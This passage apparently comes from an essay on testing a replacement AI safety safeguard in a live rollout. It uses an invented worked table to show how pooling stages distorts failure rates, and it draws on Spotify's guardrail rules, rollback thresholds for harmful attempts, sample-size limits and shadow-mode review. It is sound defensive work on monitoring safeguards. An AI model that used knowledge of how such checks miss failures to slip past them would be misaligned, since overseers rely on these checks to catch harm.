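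A company that runs its own model can fix the version for the length of the trial, as the guidelines recommend. If it can't, randomisation still helps, because an update affects both arms on the same day. But the protection disappears if the developer changes the candidate's share of traffic and then adds all the results together. In this invented example, the two safeguards are equally good, and an update between the stages doubles both failure rates:

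| Stage | Attempts against the incumbent | Successes | Attempts against the candidate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on the candidate | 950 | 38 (4%) | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| 50% on the candidate | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| Both stages added together | 1,450 | 78 (5.4%) | 550 | 42 (7.6%) |

The candidate appears 2.3 points worse, which exceeds the margin, only because most of its attempts came after the update. If the update had made the model safer, the same mistake would have made the candidate look better than it is. The developer should calculate the difference within each stage and then average the differences.

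### Stopping and returning to the incumbent

Spotify's release rule requires non-inferiority on every guardrail metric. Schultzberg and colleagues write that the rule also blocks a release if tests show that an arm did not receive its planned share of users or that the arms already differed before the change. Spotify can also make some metrics compulsory for every team, and an AI developer could do the same with the failure rate on dangerous requests.

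The timing of the tests is also worth copying. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for harm ten times as the data came in, correcting for repeated looks, so that a bad candidate could fail early. They tested for success and non-inferiority only at the end.

However, Spotify's alarms may be too insensitive for a safeguard. The method divides a 5% false-alarm rate among all the tests for harm and quality, so each of the 14 such tests in the simulations gets about 0.36%. This suits a company that would lose a useful feature whenever a false alarm made it stop. Returning to a working safeguard by mistake usually does much less harm, so an AI developer can accept more false alarms and could test for dangerous failures at the full 5%.

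The guidelines call for numerical limits, set in advance, that trigger a review, a pause or a halt. In the running example, the developer could return to the incumbent as soon as the candidate lets through a ninth harmful attempt among the first 100. This would happen about 2% of the time if the candidate is as good as the incumbent, and about 68% of the time if it misses 10% of harmful attempts. For attempts to build weapons capable of mass killing, a single confirmed success that the incumbent would have stopped may be enough reason to switch back.

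Even 100 harmful attempts can take a long time to collect. If attackers make 5,000 attempts a year and the candidate handles 5% of traffic, it will take nearly five months to receive 100. At 50% of traffic, that would take about two weeks, but a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,188 attempts in each arm, which would take nearly six months. A short rollout can catch a gross failure, but it can't replace the offline comparison.

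The developer also has to find the successful attempts, which are the ones the active safeguard didn't stop. One way is to run each safeguard in shadow mode on the traffic assigned to the other, then have people review the cases where their decisions differ and a random sample of the rest. The review has to be fast because the candidate safeguard stays in service until the results arrive.

The switch back to the incumbent should be automatic, because attacks could keep succeeding while people decide whether to make it. The developer needs to rehearse the switch before the rollout begins and keep enough computing capacity to run the incumbent for everyone. It should also avoid changing the model to suit the candidate during the trial, because the incumbent might not work as well on the changed model.
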